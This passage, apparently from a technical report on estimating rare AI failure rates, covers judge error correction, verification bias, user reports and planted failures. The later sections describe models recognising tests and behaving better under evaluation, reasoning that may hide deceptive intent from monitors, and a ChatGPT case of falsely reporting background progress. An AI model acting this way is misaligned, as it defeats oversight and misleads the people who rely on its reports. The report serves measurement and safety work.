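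|---|---|
| Random sample, judge ignored | 71% |
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen correction | 82% |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 74% |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 54% |
| Separate samples of the judge's positives and negatives | 24% |

As in the earlier two-phase examples, most samples (about 83 percent here) would contain no failures among the negatives, and the estimate would then be about 900. The 95 percent upper limit on missed failures would be about 1,600, so the developer couldn't rule out that the judge misses more failures than it finds.

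In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested a similar idea on search results. They estimated how well three open-weight models agreed with people about which documents were relevant. Of the features they tried for grouping the verdicts, the model's own label best predicted whether the verdict was right, ahead of the probability the model gave that label. Sampling by group cut the number of human labels needed to estimate agreement with a given precision by up to 85 percent.

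### Rogan-Gladen against prediction-powered inference

The order of the middle rows in the table holds in general. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with randomly chosen labels and an imperfect judge, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Using the best λ reduces the variance further, to that of maximum likelihood and the precision-based formula above. No standard estimator can have a smaller large-sample variance without further assumptions.

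They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90 percent intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. The lowest true rate in their simulations was 10 percent, so the tests don't show how the methods behave with rare failures, when λ itself is hard to estimate.

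Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate p, r and f together by maximum likelihood, restricting r and f to ranges that the human labels make plausible. On data about unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by around 9 percent compared with the best alternatives, and by over 30 percent when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and had few labels. The restriction biases the estimate if the ranges are wrong. They show that an error in f matters (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in r, which is 999 times as much at a prevalence of 0.1 percent.

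Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen on different grounds. Precision changes with prevalence, while r and f might stay the same. Suppose the developer measures the judge's precision once and reuses it after a fix that halves the number of failures to 500. The judge now reports 1,450 failures, and its precision has dropped from 47 to 31 percent. The old precision and miss rate give an estimate of 787 failures, while Rogan-Gladen with the old r and f gives 500, the correct number. Labels from an earlier population can therefore be useful, but only if the judge flags the new failures and the new ordinary conversations at the same rates as the old ones.

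### Why error rates don't carry over

That condition often fails when the model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The study's two judges were both much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen.

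| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made an already wrong estimate worse, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. With separate error rates, the intervals were about 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

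Fiedler recommends checking whether r − f differs between the models before using the same error rates for both. This check isn't sensitive enough for rare failures. Suppose the prevalence stays at 0.1 percent, but the judge wrongly flags fewer of the new version's ordinary replies, so f falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The value of r − f changes only from 0.8990 to 0.8995, which no realistic sample would detect. Yet correcting with the old f would put the new prevalence at 0.044 percent, wrongly suggesting a 56 percent improvement.

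Balanced test sets cause a similar problem. A set of 100 failures and 100 ordinary conversations can give a useful estimate of r. But even if the judge makes no false positives on it, the rule of three only shows that f is below 3 percent, which is 30 times the prevalence. The judge's precision on such a set would be 99.9 percent, compared with 47 percent in the log.

The choice of ordinary conversations matters too, because f is an average over easy and hard ones. Suppose the judge's 999 false positives include 5 percent of the ordinary conversations the monitor flagged and 0.05 percent of the rest. A validation sample split equally between flagged and unflagged conversations would give an f of 2.4 percent unless the developer weighted the sample. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their validation items at random from the main sample and keep the weights the items had there. At Pinterest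 these weights also reflect views, so the estimates of r and f describe the content users see.

When the validation data come from a different source than the data being corrected, the correction assumes that the error rates are the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The validation set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates also apply to those pairs "plausible but untested".

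### Pinterest's rule for when to correct

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and monitors r and f separately. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the judge's labels and human labels approaches the minimum detectable change.

For rare failures, f/m is almost exactly the share of the judge's positives that are false. The first condition therefore means a precision below about 90 percent, which experts can check roughly by reading a hundred positives. In the running example, precision is 47 percent, so the developer needs to correct the measured rate. The condition doesn't protect against missed failures. If f were a tenth of the measured rate and sensitivity were 0.5, the measured rate would be 44 percent below the true rate. The comparison with human labels can reveal this error if it includes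 enough of the judge's negatives.

Label errors usually push estimates of a rare rate upwards, so Pinterest is suspicious of sudden rises. The judge relabels the same items, and experts check the positives that most influence the estimate. If these checks confirm a bias, the team re-estimates r and f and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

Pinterest's tests on expert-labelled items also show that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of judge. In one policy area, the sensitivity of individual models ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single trained human reviewer to 4 points above. The majority vote of three human reviewers had a sensitivity 3.3 points higher than a single reviewer's and a false positive rate 1.9 points lower. The single reviewer's false positive rate must therefore have been at least 1.9 percent. At that rate on ordinary content, false positives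 would far outnumber rare violations, so the test items are probably much harder than typical content.

### Judges that share the model's errors

A judge is most likely to miss the failures it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

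Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the marking key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers advise measuring error rates separately for every pair of model and judge. Otherwise, a developer could mistake a drop in the judge's sensitivity for an improvement in the model. If a new version's failures resemble the judge's own mistakes and sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the judge will catch a third fewer real failures even if the model fails just as often.

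Sharing a provider with the model it assesses doesn't always change a judge's error. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed. Its net error was −4.1 percentage points on that model's output and −3.9 on the others'. The judge was matching titles to catalogue entries, and a judge and a model are less likely to share a misconception about that than about a question of fact or policy.

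Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. The design effect for clustered conversations applies here too, so n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 92 percent for each alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. Even a unanimous panel is therefore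 a poor substitute for a reference label. Switching to another type of system may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

### When no label is certain

Even experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure, so no verdict can serve as a perfect reference. One option is to label each output more than once and infer the error rates from the disagreements. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) analyses the simplest case, in which the same imperfect test classifies people twice.

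Labelling each item twice gives three proportions: items with two positive labels, two negative labels, or one of each. These add up to 1, so only two are independent, which is too few to estimate the three unknowns p, r and f. Bekmetjev and colleagues therefore assume a known relationship between sensitivity and specificity. In the simplest version, the two are equal. If the error rate is e for both, the two labels disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so the observed disagreement rate gives e and then p. A third round of labelling would make the assumption unnecessary.

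If the judge labels the log twice and its errors on the two runs are independent, it would call 811 conversations failures both times. Of these, 810 would be real failures, because an independent false positive rarely happens twice on the same conversation. The equal-error method would estimate a prevalence of 0.08 percent, which is fairly close to the truth even though this judge's sensitivity and specificity are far from equal. But a judge often repeats its mistakes when it labels the same text again. If it repeated every error, the two runs would agree perfectly, and the method would estimate that the judge makes no errors and that the prevalence is 0.19 percent.

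Bekmetjev and colleagues call independent errors crucial to relabelling. When errors are independent, relabelling can be cheaper than buying perfect labels. In one comparison, the condition had 1 percent prevalence, the imperfect test was 95 percent accurate and a perfect test cost 100 times as much. For the same budget, two-phase sampling had 2.78 times the standard error of relabelling. At lower prevalence, relabelling can fail even when errors are independent. In their worst simulation, the true prevalence was 0.1 percent, the test was 80 percent accurate and the average estimate was 3.0 percent.

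Latent class models extend the idea to several different judges. They treat the true status of each output as hidden and estimate the prevalence and error rates that best fit the judges' labels. Three judges can produce eight patterns of labels, which provide seven independent proportions, and there are seven unknowns: the prevalence, and r and f for each judge. The standard model assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true status is fixed. With three judges, estimating the unknowns uses all seven proportions, so none are left to test that assumption. If all three judges mislabel the same 999 ordinary conversations, the model will count those as failures too and estimate a prevalence of about 0.2 percent.

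Adding a fourth judge gives 15 proportions for estimating nine unknowns, which leaves room to model some dependence between the judges' errors. Salim and Welsh (2009), in *Designing 2-phase prevalence studies in the absence of a "gold standard" test*, use random effects to model such dependence in psychiatric surveys. Random effects are hidden traits of a person that make several tests err together. The results depend on how well the model describes the dependence, and no such model can count failures that every judge and reviewer misses. Salim and Welsh stress the importance of second-phase data on people who tested negative in the first phase. For a developer, that means having experts read some conversations that neither the monitor nor the judge flagged.

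## Selective checking and selective reporting

Reviewers often concentrate on outputs that a monitor flagged or a user complained about. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it distorts estimates of how common they are and how well the monitor works, because outputs that look like failures are more likely to be reviewed.

### Verification bias

If the developer in the running example reviews only flagged conversations, the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 100 percent instead of 70 percent, because the monitor caught every failure the reviewers find. The false positive rate also appears to be 100 percent instead of 0.93 percent, because every ordinary conversation they read was flagged too.

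Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to have the definitive test that confirms or rules out the disease. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54 percent of them.

Reviewing some unflagged conversations doesn't remove the bias if the developer pools the verdicts. With 1,000 reviews from each group, reviewers would find about 70 flagged failures and 0.3 unflagged ones, which would put the sensitivity at 99.6 percent. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group back up to its full size:

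sensitivity = N₁q₁ / (N₁q₁ + N₀q₀),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of failures among those reviewed in each group. In the example, N₁q₁ is 700 and N₀q₀ is 300, so the corrected sensitivity is 70 percent. Precision needs no correction here, because it depends only on the flagged group.

The correction is right for large samples but unreliable when reviewers find few missed failures. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find five. The uncorrected sensitivity is 91 percent and the corrected sensitivity is 57 percent. If the biopsies of patients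 with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77 percent. It would be 87 percent with one cancer and 100 percent with none.

For the developer, finding a single unflagged failure changes the estimate even more. Under the best split of the 2,000 reviews, with 18 flagged failures found, the corrected sensitivity is 100 percent if reviewers find no unflagged failures, 55 percent if they find one and 38 percent if they find two. None of these is close to 70 percent, and reviewers find no unflagged failures in 59 percent of samples. Cronin and Vickers point to a real study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent for a cervical cancer test because it had found no missed cases. Finding one would have reduced the figure to 70 percent.

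### When the chance of a check depends on the truth

Like weighting, the correction assumes that verdicts are missing at random once we know whether the monitor flagged a conversation. In medical studies, doctors often break this assumption because they also consider symptoms that the researchers didn't record when deciding which patients to check.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) shows how much the assumption can matter. In its data, 2,688 patients had a heart scan, but only 471 of them went on to have the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. The last column below is the share of patients who have heart disease, as implied by each set of results.

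| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 45.7% | 42% |
| Correction assuming missing at random | 81.9% | 45.7% | 30% |
| Model in which verification depends on disease | 71.2% | 65.5% | 49% |

The two corrections move the prevalence in opposite directions. The third row also shows that precision can be wrong when verdicts aren't missing at random. Nobody knows how many of the other 2,217 patients had the disease, so the choice between the corrections depends on what doctors knew when they referred patients.

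For a developer, random selection prevents this problem unless some of the selected conversations never get a verdict.

### Missing verdicts

Some verdicts may be missing because reviewers ran out of time, skipped an upsetting conversation or passed a difficult one to a specialist. Whether the developer can correct for these gaps depends on their cause.

Suppose reviewers start with the highest scores, as a platform might do to remove harmful content quickly. By the deadline they have finished all 258 selected flagged conversations but only 871 of the 1,742 unflagged ones, and for now suppose that those 871 are typical of the unflagged group. The developer could analyse the verdicts in three ways:

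| Treatment of the missing verdicts | Average estimate of failures |
|---|---|
| Keep the original weights and count missing verdicts as non-failures | 850 |
| Keep the original weights and scale the total up by 2,000/1,129 | 1,510 |
| Recalculate each stratum's weight from its completed reviews | 1,000 |

Liu warns against the second method because the finished reviews contain too many suspicious items. The third method, post-stratification, gives each reviewed unflagged conversation a weight of about 1,137 instead of 568 to make up for the half that reviewers didn't reach.

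Post-stratification needs strata fine enough to reflect the order of review. If reviewers also work from high to low scores within the unflagged group, the 871 conversations they finish will have higher scores than the rest. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 240 of the 300 missed failures are among the 90,000 conversations just below the threshold. The estimate would then average about 1,230 failures. Treating those 90,000 as a separate stratum would bring the average back to 1,000, provided the reviewers had finished a random selection in each stratum.

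No choice of strata helps when the delay depends on the verdict. Liu gives the example of violating videos that take longer to confirm because they need extra steps. Suppose reviewers have settled 95 percent of the ordinary conversations by the deadline but only half of the failures. Failures are then underrepresented in every stratum, and the estimate averages about 540 instead of 1,000.

Liu recommends waiting until few verdicts are missing. When failures are rare, the number of missing verdicts must be small compared with the number of failures in the sample. In this example, only about 5 percent of the verdicts are missing, but the estimate is 46 percent too low. Counting every missing verdict as a failure would give a safe upper limit, but it would be too high to be useful, because the roughly 87 unfinished reviews of unflagged cases would add almost 50,000 failures to the estimate.

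A more informative approach is to assume a range for k, the ratio of a failure's chance of getting a verdict to an ordinary conversation's chance. When failures are rare, the estimate is about k times the true number. If k is between 0.5 and 1, an estimate of 540 means there were between 540 and about 1,080 failures. Arifin and Yusof describe a medical method that similarly uses ranges for this ratio to bound sensitivity. Here, though, only about 108 of the 2,000 reviews are unfinished, so the developer would do better to finish them before publishing a figure.

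### What user reports count

Complaints, thumbs-down ratings and incident reports also form a sample of failures, but nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. If users report a share c of the F failures and a share d of the O ordinary conversations, the expected number of reports is

cF + dO.

Suppose users report 3 percent of the 1,000 failures and 0.1 percent of the 999,000 ordinary conversations. The developer receives about 1,030 reports, of which 30 concern real failures. If the number of confirmed failures rises to 60 the next month, the developer can't tell from the reports alone whether there were twice as many failures (F) or users became twice as likely to report them (c).

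The share c is usually small. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google rated only 0.6 percent of about 36,000 turns. In *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a sample of 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant contained only 65 clicks on the dislike button, but 199 complaints in words, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. Some of the repeats may reflect dissatisfaction, but a user can also repeat a request to get a second version of a good answer.

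The share of failures that users report also varies between kinds of failure. Users have little reason to report an answer they wanted, such as instructions for something harmful, and they can't report an error they didn't notice. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed expressed continued belief instead of regret. A count of thumbs-down ratings would miss many failures like these.

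Sharma and colleagues also used the rated conversations to look for a trend over time, because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise may reflect changes in Claude, in its users' needs, or in the kind of people who give ratings, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause.

Pinterest can compare user reports with its daily estimates of prevalence. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports across policies. Because Pinterest had confirmed these reports, false complaints can't explain the weak correlation. The researchers note that people under-report many harms and that some don't report content they were looking for.

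### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports of side effects for decades. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with more intensive searches. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

Multiplying reports by a standard factor would not give a reliable count of failures, because the share that goes unreported varies widely between studies. If 94 percent of failures went unreported, 30 confirmed reports would mean 500 failures. The middle half of the studies ranges from 82 to 98 percent unreported, so the same 30 reports could mean anywhere from about 170 to 1,500 failures, a ninefold difference.

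Severe reactions don't reliably get reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4 percent of those cases reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Each report would represent about 25 cases in the first study and 1.4 in the second.

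Publicity can quickly change the number of reports. After New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of an antidepressant, the national centre received an average of six reports a month. The average rose to 79 during four months of television coverage about side effects, according to MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. They attribute the increase to a nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms, or blame the drug for common ones, because they expect it to cause harm. Some of the extra reports may instead have come from patients who already had symptoms and learned from the news that they could report them, and the monthly counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

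Official warnings and changes in the law can have similar effects. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* notes that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. Doctors may simply have learned to recognise and report it. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes a rise in reports to the European database after new rules took effect in 2012, which seems to come mainly from non-serious reports by consumers and other non-professionals. A developer who adds a more prominent complaint button should expect a similar rise in complaints.

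### Adverse-event reporting for AI

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a government system for reporting harm caused by AI. Its designers would have to decide which events to include, what information to collect, who must report and by when, who may see the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because broad or vague duties could discourage people from taking part or fill the system with poor data.

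Such a system could alert regulators to harms that developers missed or didn't disclose. But like existing incident databases, it wouldn't give failure rates by itself. Mandatory reporting wouldn't fully solve this, because companies may not recognise an event as reportable.

Medical devices show why a low number of reports is hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2 percent of the AI devices that the US regulator had cleared by July 2023, a lower share than for other devices cleared through the same route. The AI devices may be safer, or doctors may often fail to notice when software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well the regulator's database captures problems specific to AI.

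### Using reports to choose what to review

Reports are still useful for deciding where to look. The developer can treat reported conversations as a stratum, sample them more heavily, and review a random sample of conversations that nobody reported.

Suppose users report 1,000 of the unflagged conversations, and 50 of these contain a failure. The log now has three strata:

| | Conversations | Failures | Reviews under Neyman allocation |
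|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 700 | 276 |
| Reported but not flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 24 |
| Neither | 989,000 | 250 | 1,700 |

The relative standard error falls from 44 to 41 percent. The gain is small because users reported only 50 of the 300 failures that the monitor missed. If they had reported 200 of them, the gain would have been much larger.

If a user complains about a conversation after the developer has drawn the sample, the conversation should keep its original stratum and weight. Support staff may want to read the most alarming complaints straight away, and the verdicts on those conversations can help engineers fix the model. But because staff didn't choose the conversations at random from the stratum, the verdicts shouldn't enter the weighted estimate unless the random draw also selected those conversations.

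This design can help explain a sudden doubling of reports. If users have only become more willing to complain, the failure rate among randomly selected flagged conversations should stay the same. If every kind of failure has doubled, the 276 flagged conversations reviewed should contain about 39 failures instead of 19, a difference the developer has a reasonable chance of detecting. An increase in failures that the monitor misses would be much harder to detect, because reviewing 1,700 of the remaining conversations turns up fewer than one failure on average.

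### Looking for dissatisfaction that users don't report

Users often show annoyance without rating the answer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times the share with an explicit rating. Human reviewers agreed with 85 percent of the negative labels they checked. But the method measures how the user felt about an answer, and a user can be happy with code that contains a subtle error.

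Dissatisfaction is harder to detect when users express it less openly. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with users' reports of dissatisfaction. Users reported being dissatisfied in 17.8 percent of the English data, so random guessing would have an average precision of 17.8 percent. The best models exceeded this by up to 15 percentage points.

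To find failures that its tests didn't cover, OpenAI had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then check whether ChatGPT had caused it (*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan, 2026). In one case, a user made an ambiguous request and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, so the user lost all their data. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and later reported progress it hadn't made. The judges also found some misbehaviour that users apparently hadn't noticed.

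Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. This makes them a good place to look for new kinds of failure, but sampling them more heavily hardly improves an estimate of the overall rate. Under the square-root rule, reviewers should sample a group that fails twice as often as the rest only 1.4 times as heavily. That reduces the variance by at most 3 percent compared with random sampling, however large the group is. A judge that can see the user's annoyance may also check more closely for violations, so the judging method could explain part of the twofold difference.

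### When verdicts retrain the monitor

Developers often use reviewers' past verdicts to train the next version of a monitor. If reviewers read mainly flagged conversations, most of the failures in the new training data will be ones the old monitor already caught. The problem is worse if engineers label every unreviewed conversation as ordinary. The 300 missed failures then become examples of acceptable behaviour, the new monitor gives similar conversations lower scores, and reviewers become even less likely to see them.

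A developer who reviews only flagged conversations can't tell from past verdicts how many failures the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor flags 700 failures, and the number it misses doubles from 300 to 600. Its true sensitivity falls from 70 to 54 percent, but the developer still finds 700 failures and calculates a sensitivity of 100 percent.

The defensive mixture from the section on dividing the review budget also helps here, because it sends some conversations to reviewers regardless of their scores. The developer can reserve these randomly selected conversations for testing new monitors and train on the other verdicts, using their inverse-probability weights so that the training data reflect the log.

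The developer also has to save each conversation's inclusion probability when it draws the sample. Suppose reviewers found a failure in a flagged conversation with a weight of 39, and a retrained monitor no longer flags that conversation. If the developer recalculated the weight from the new score, that one failure would count as 568 failures. With the original weights, retraining doesn't bias the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that updates to Pinterest's risk models have modestly changed the width of the confidence intervals but haven't shifted the measured level. Pinterest also keeps the judge separate from the models that enforce its rules, and never uses a risk score as a label.

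A similar loop can form when developers train the language model itself on user feedback. Suppose users notice half of the 1,000 failures and report 6 percent of those, which gives 30 reports. If training then removes 80 percent of the failures that users notice and none of the others, reports fall by 80 percent, from 30 to six, but total failures fall by only 40 percent, to 600. Training could also make the unnoticed failures more common if users like them. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering of two answers, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

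## Failures that stay hidden even when an output is reviewed

Reviewers can miss a failure in an output they have read. The failure may be subtle, such as one wrong step in a long calculation. The reviewer may lack the evidence to recognise it, as when the output includes a claim that some code was tested and the reviewer can't see what the model ran. Or the failure may be that the output misleads readers, and it may mislead the reviewer too.

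Weighting can't correct for these misses, because a missed failure adds zero to the estimate whatever its weight. Let zᵢ be 1 if a reviewer who read conversation i would report a failure, and 0 otherwise. The weighted estimate uses reviewers' verdicts, so its average over all possible samples is (1/N) Σ zᵢ instead of the true prevalence, (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

### Why more reviews don't help

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 failures in the developer's log are open, meaning that a careful reader can see them in the text, and the other 500 are concealed. Reviewers recognise an open failure with probability 0.9 and a concealed one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that they read the whole log, so there is no sampling error, and that they raise no false alarms. On average they find 450 open failures and 100 concealed ones, or 550 in total. The developer doesn't know that the reviewers' overall sensitivity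 is 55 percent.

If p is the prevalence and r is the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of conversations they report as failures is

m = pr.

Reviewing gives the developer m, but not the prevalence p or the sensitivity r separately. Any prevalence p′ between m and 1, combined with a sensitivity of m/p′, would produce the same verdicts on average. The 550 findings are compatible with 550 failures and perfect reviewers, with 1,000 failures and a sensitivity of 55 percent, or with 5,500 failures and a sensitivity of 10 percent. Statisticians say that p is not identifiable, because even an unlimited number of reviews couldn't determine it. Dividing the log by topic or score doesn't help, because each group has its own equation, m(x) = p(x)r(x), with two unknowns.

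The developer therefore needs an assumption from outside the reviews, and the estimate can be no better than that assumption.

### Judging without the model's reasoning

Some failures are hard to recognise without the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it replies. Williams and colleagues count a statement as a fabricated fact only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. Someone who sees only the reply can't distinguish this from an honest mistake.

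In OpenAI's WildChat experiments, hiding the trace from the judge made forecasts only slightly worse on average. Williams and colleagues report that the error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, not a statistically significant difference. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, which means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. Sheahan and Carroll report that the error for this category roughly tripled. The judge found it in 246.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. A confident reply gives little sign of doubts that appear only in the reasoning, so missed failures are a natural explanation. However, the error is a ratio between the forecast and the real rate, so false alarms could also increase it.

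The real rates in this comparison came from judges who could see the trace, so the rates exclude any failure that the trace doesn't reveal. Williams and colleagues warn that reviewers often can't detect deceptive or strategic behaviour unless the model's reasoning shows its intent. They think the reasoning of current models generally does, but future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to obscure their intent. A fall in the measured rate of concealed uncertainty could therefore mean either that the model conceals less or that its reasoning has become harder to read.

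The same problem affects OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit recognised only one in five occurrences, the lowest prevalence it could rule out would rise from 2.86 to about 14 per 100,000. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one relatively common behaviour.

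### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Reviewers can then judge every test output correctly and still underestimate the failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations but in only 0.02 percent of conversations it recognises as tests. If it recognises nearly all the tests, the measured rate will be about a fifth of the real one, however many outputs the reviewers read.

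Williams and colleagues compared how much GPT-5.2's conversations looked like tests when they came from traditional tests, simulated deployment and real use. A separate run of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming" (reasoning about the oversight process).

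| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming means covertly pursuing aims of the model's own, and reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

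The first column shows that a model can identify tests when asked, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions, but not that it considers whether it is being tested when unprompted. On SWE-Bench, the monitor found no mention of an alignment test in the model's reasoning. The 26.8 percent figure comes almost entirely from one scheming test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7 percent. The rate was zero in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

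The evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is less direct, because it relies on another model's interpretation of the reasoning. That monitor rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions from 0 to 100, and its ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. An experiment that removed the signs of a test and compared failure rates would be more convincing. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer shouldn't treat a failure rate from traditional tests as an estimate for real use. Sampling or replaying real conversations avoids most of this bias.

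### Planted failures

The developer can measure sensitivity by planting known failures among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace this idea in software engineering to Mills, who proposed it in 1972. If testers find s of S planted defects and n real ones, the estimated number of real defects is

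n × S/s.

The formula assumes that planted and real defects are equally easy to find. Suppose the developer plants 100 open failures and reviewers find 90. Dividing the 550 real failures they found by 0.9 gives an estimate of 611, well short of the actual 1,000, because the planted failures measure only how well reviewers find open ones. Planting more open failures would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

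Software engineers had this difficulty too. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes estimates based on them inaccurate. One likely reason is that people can plant only the kinds of defect they already know about.

Planting some concealed failures helps, but the estimate then depends on the mix of open and concealed failures planted. With 80 open and 20 concealed failures, reviewers would find about 76 of the 100, and the estimate would be 724 instead of the true 1,000. Correcting for each kind separately is better. If reviewers find 90 percent of the planted open failures and 20 percent of the planted concealed ones, dividing the 450 open and 100 concealed real failures they found by those rates gives 450/0.9 + 100/0.2 = 1,000.

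That result holds only if the planted concealed failures are as hard to recognise as the real ones. If reviewers had only a 0.1 chance of recognising each real one, they would find 50, and the estimate would be 750. Planted failures are therefore more useful for detecting bad reviewing than for confirming good reviewing. Reviewers who miss half of the planted failures are probably missing many real ones too, but reviewers who find 90 percent may have done so because the planted failures were easier to recognise.

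### Two independent detectors

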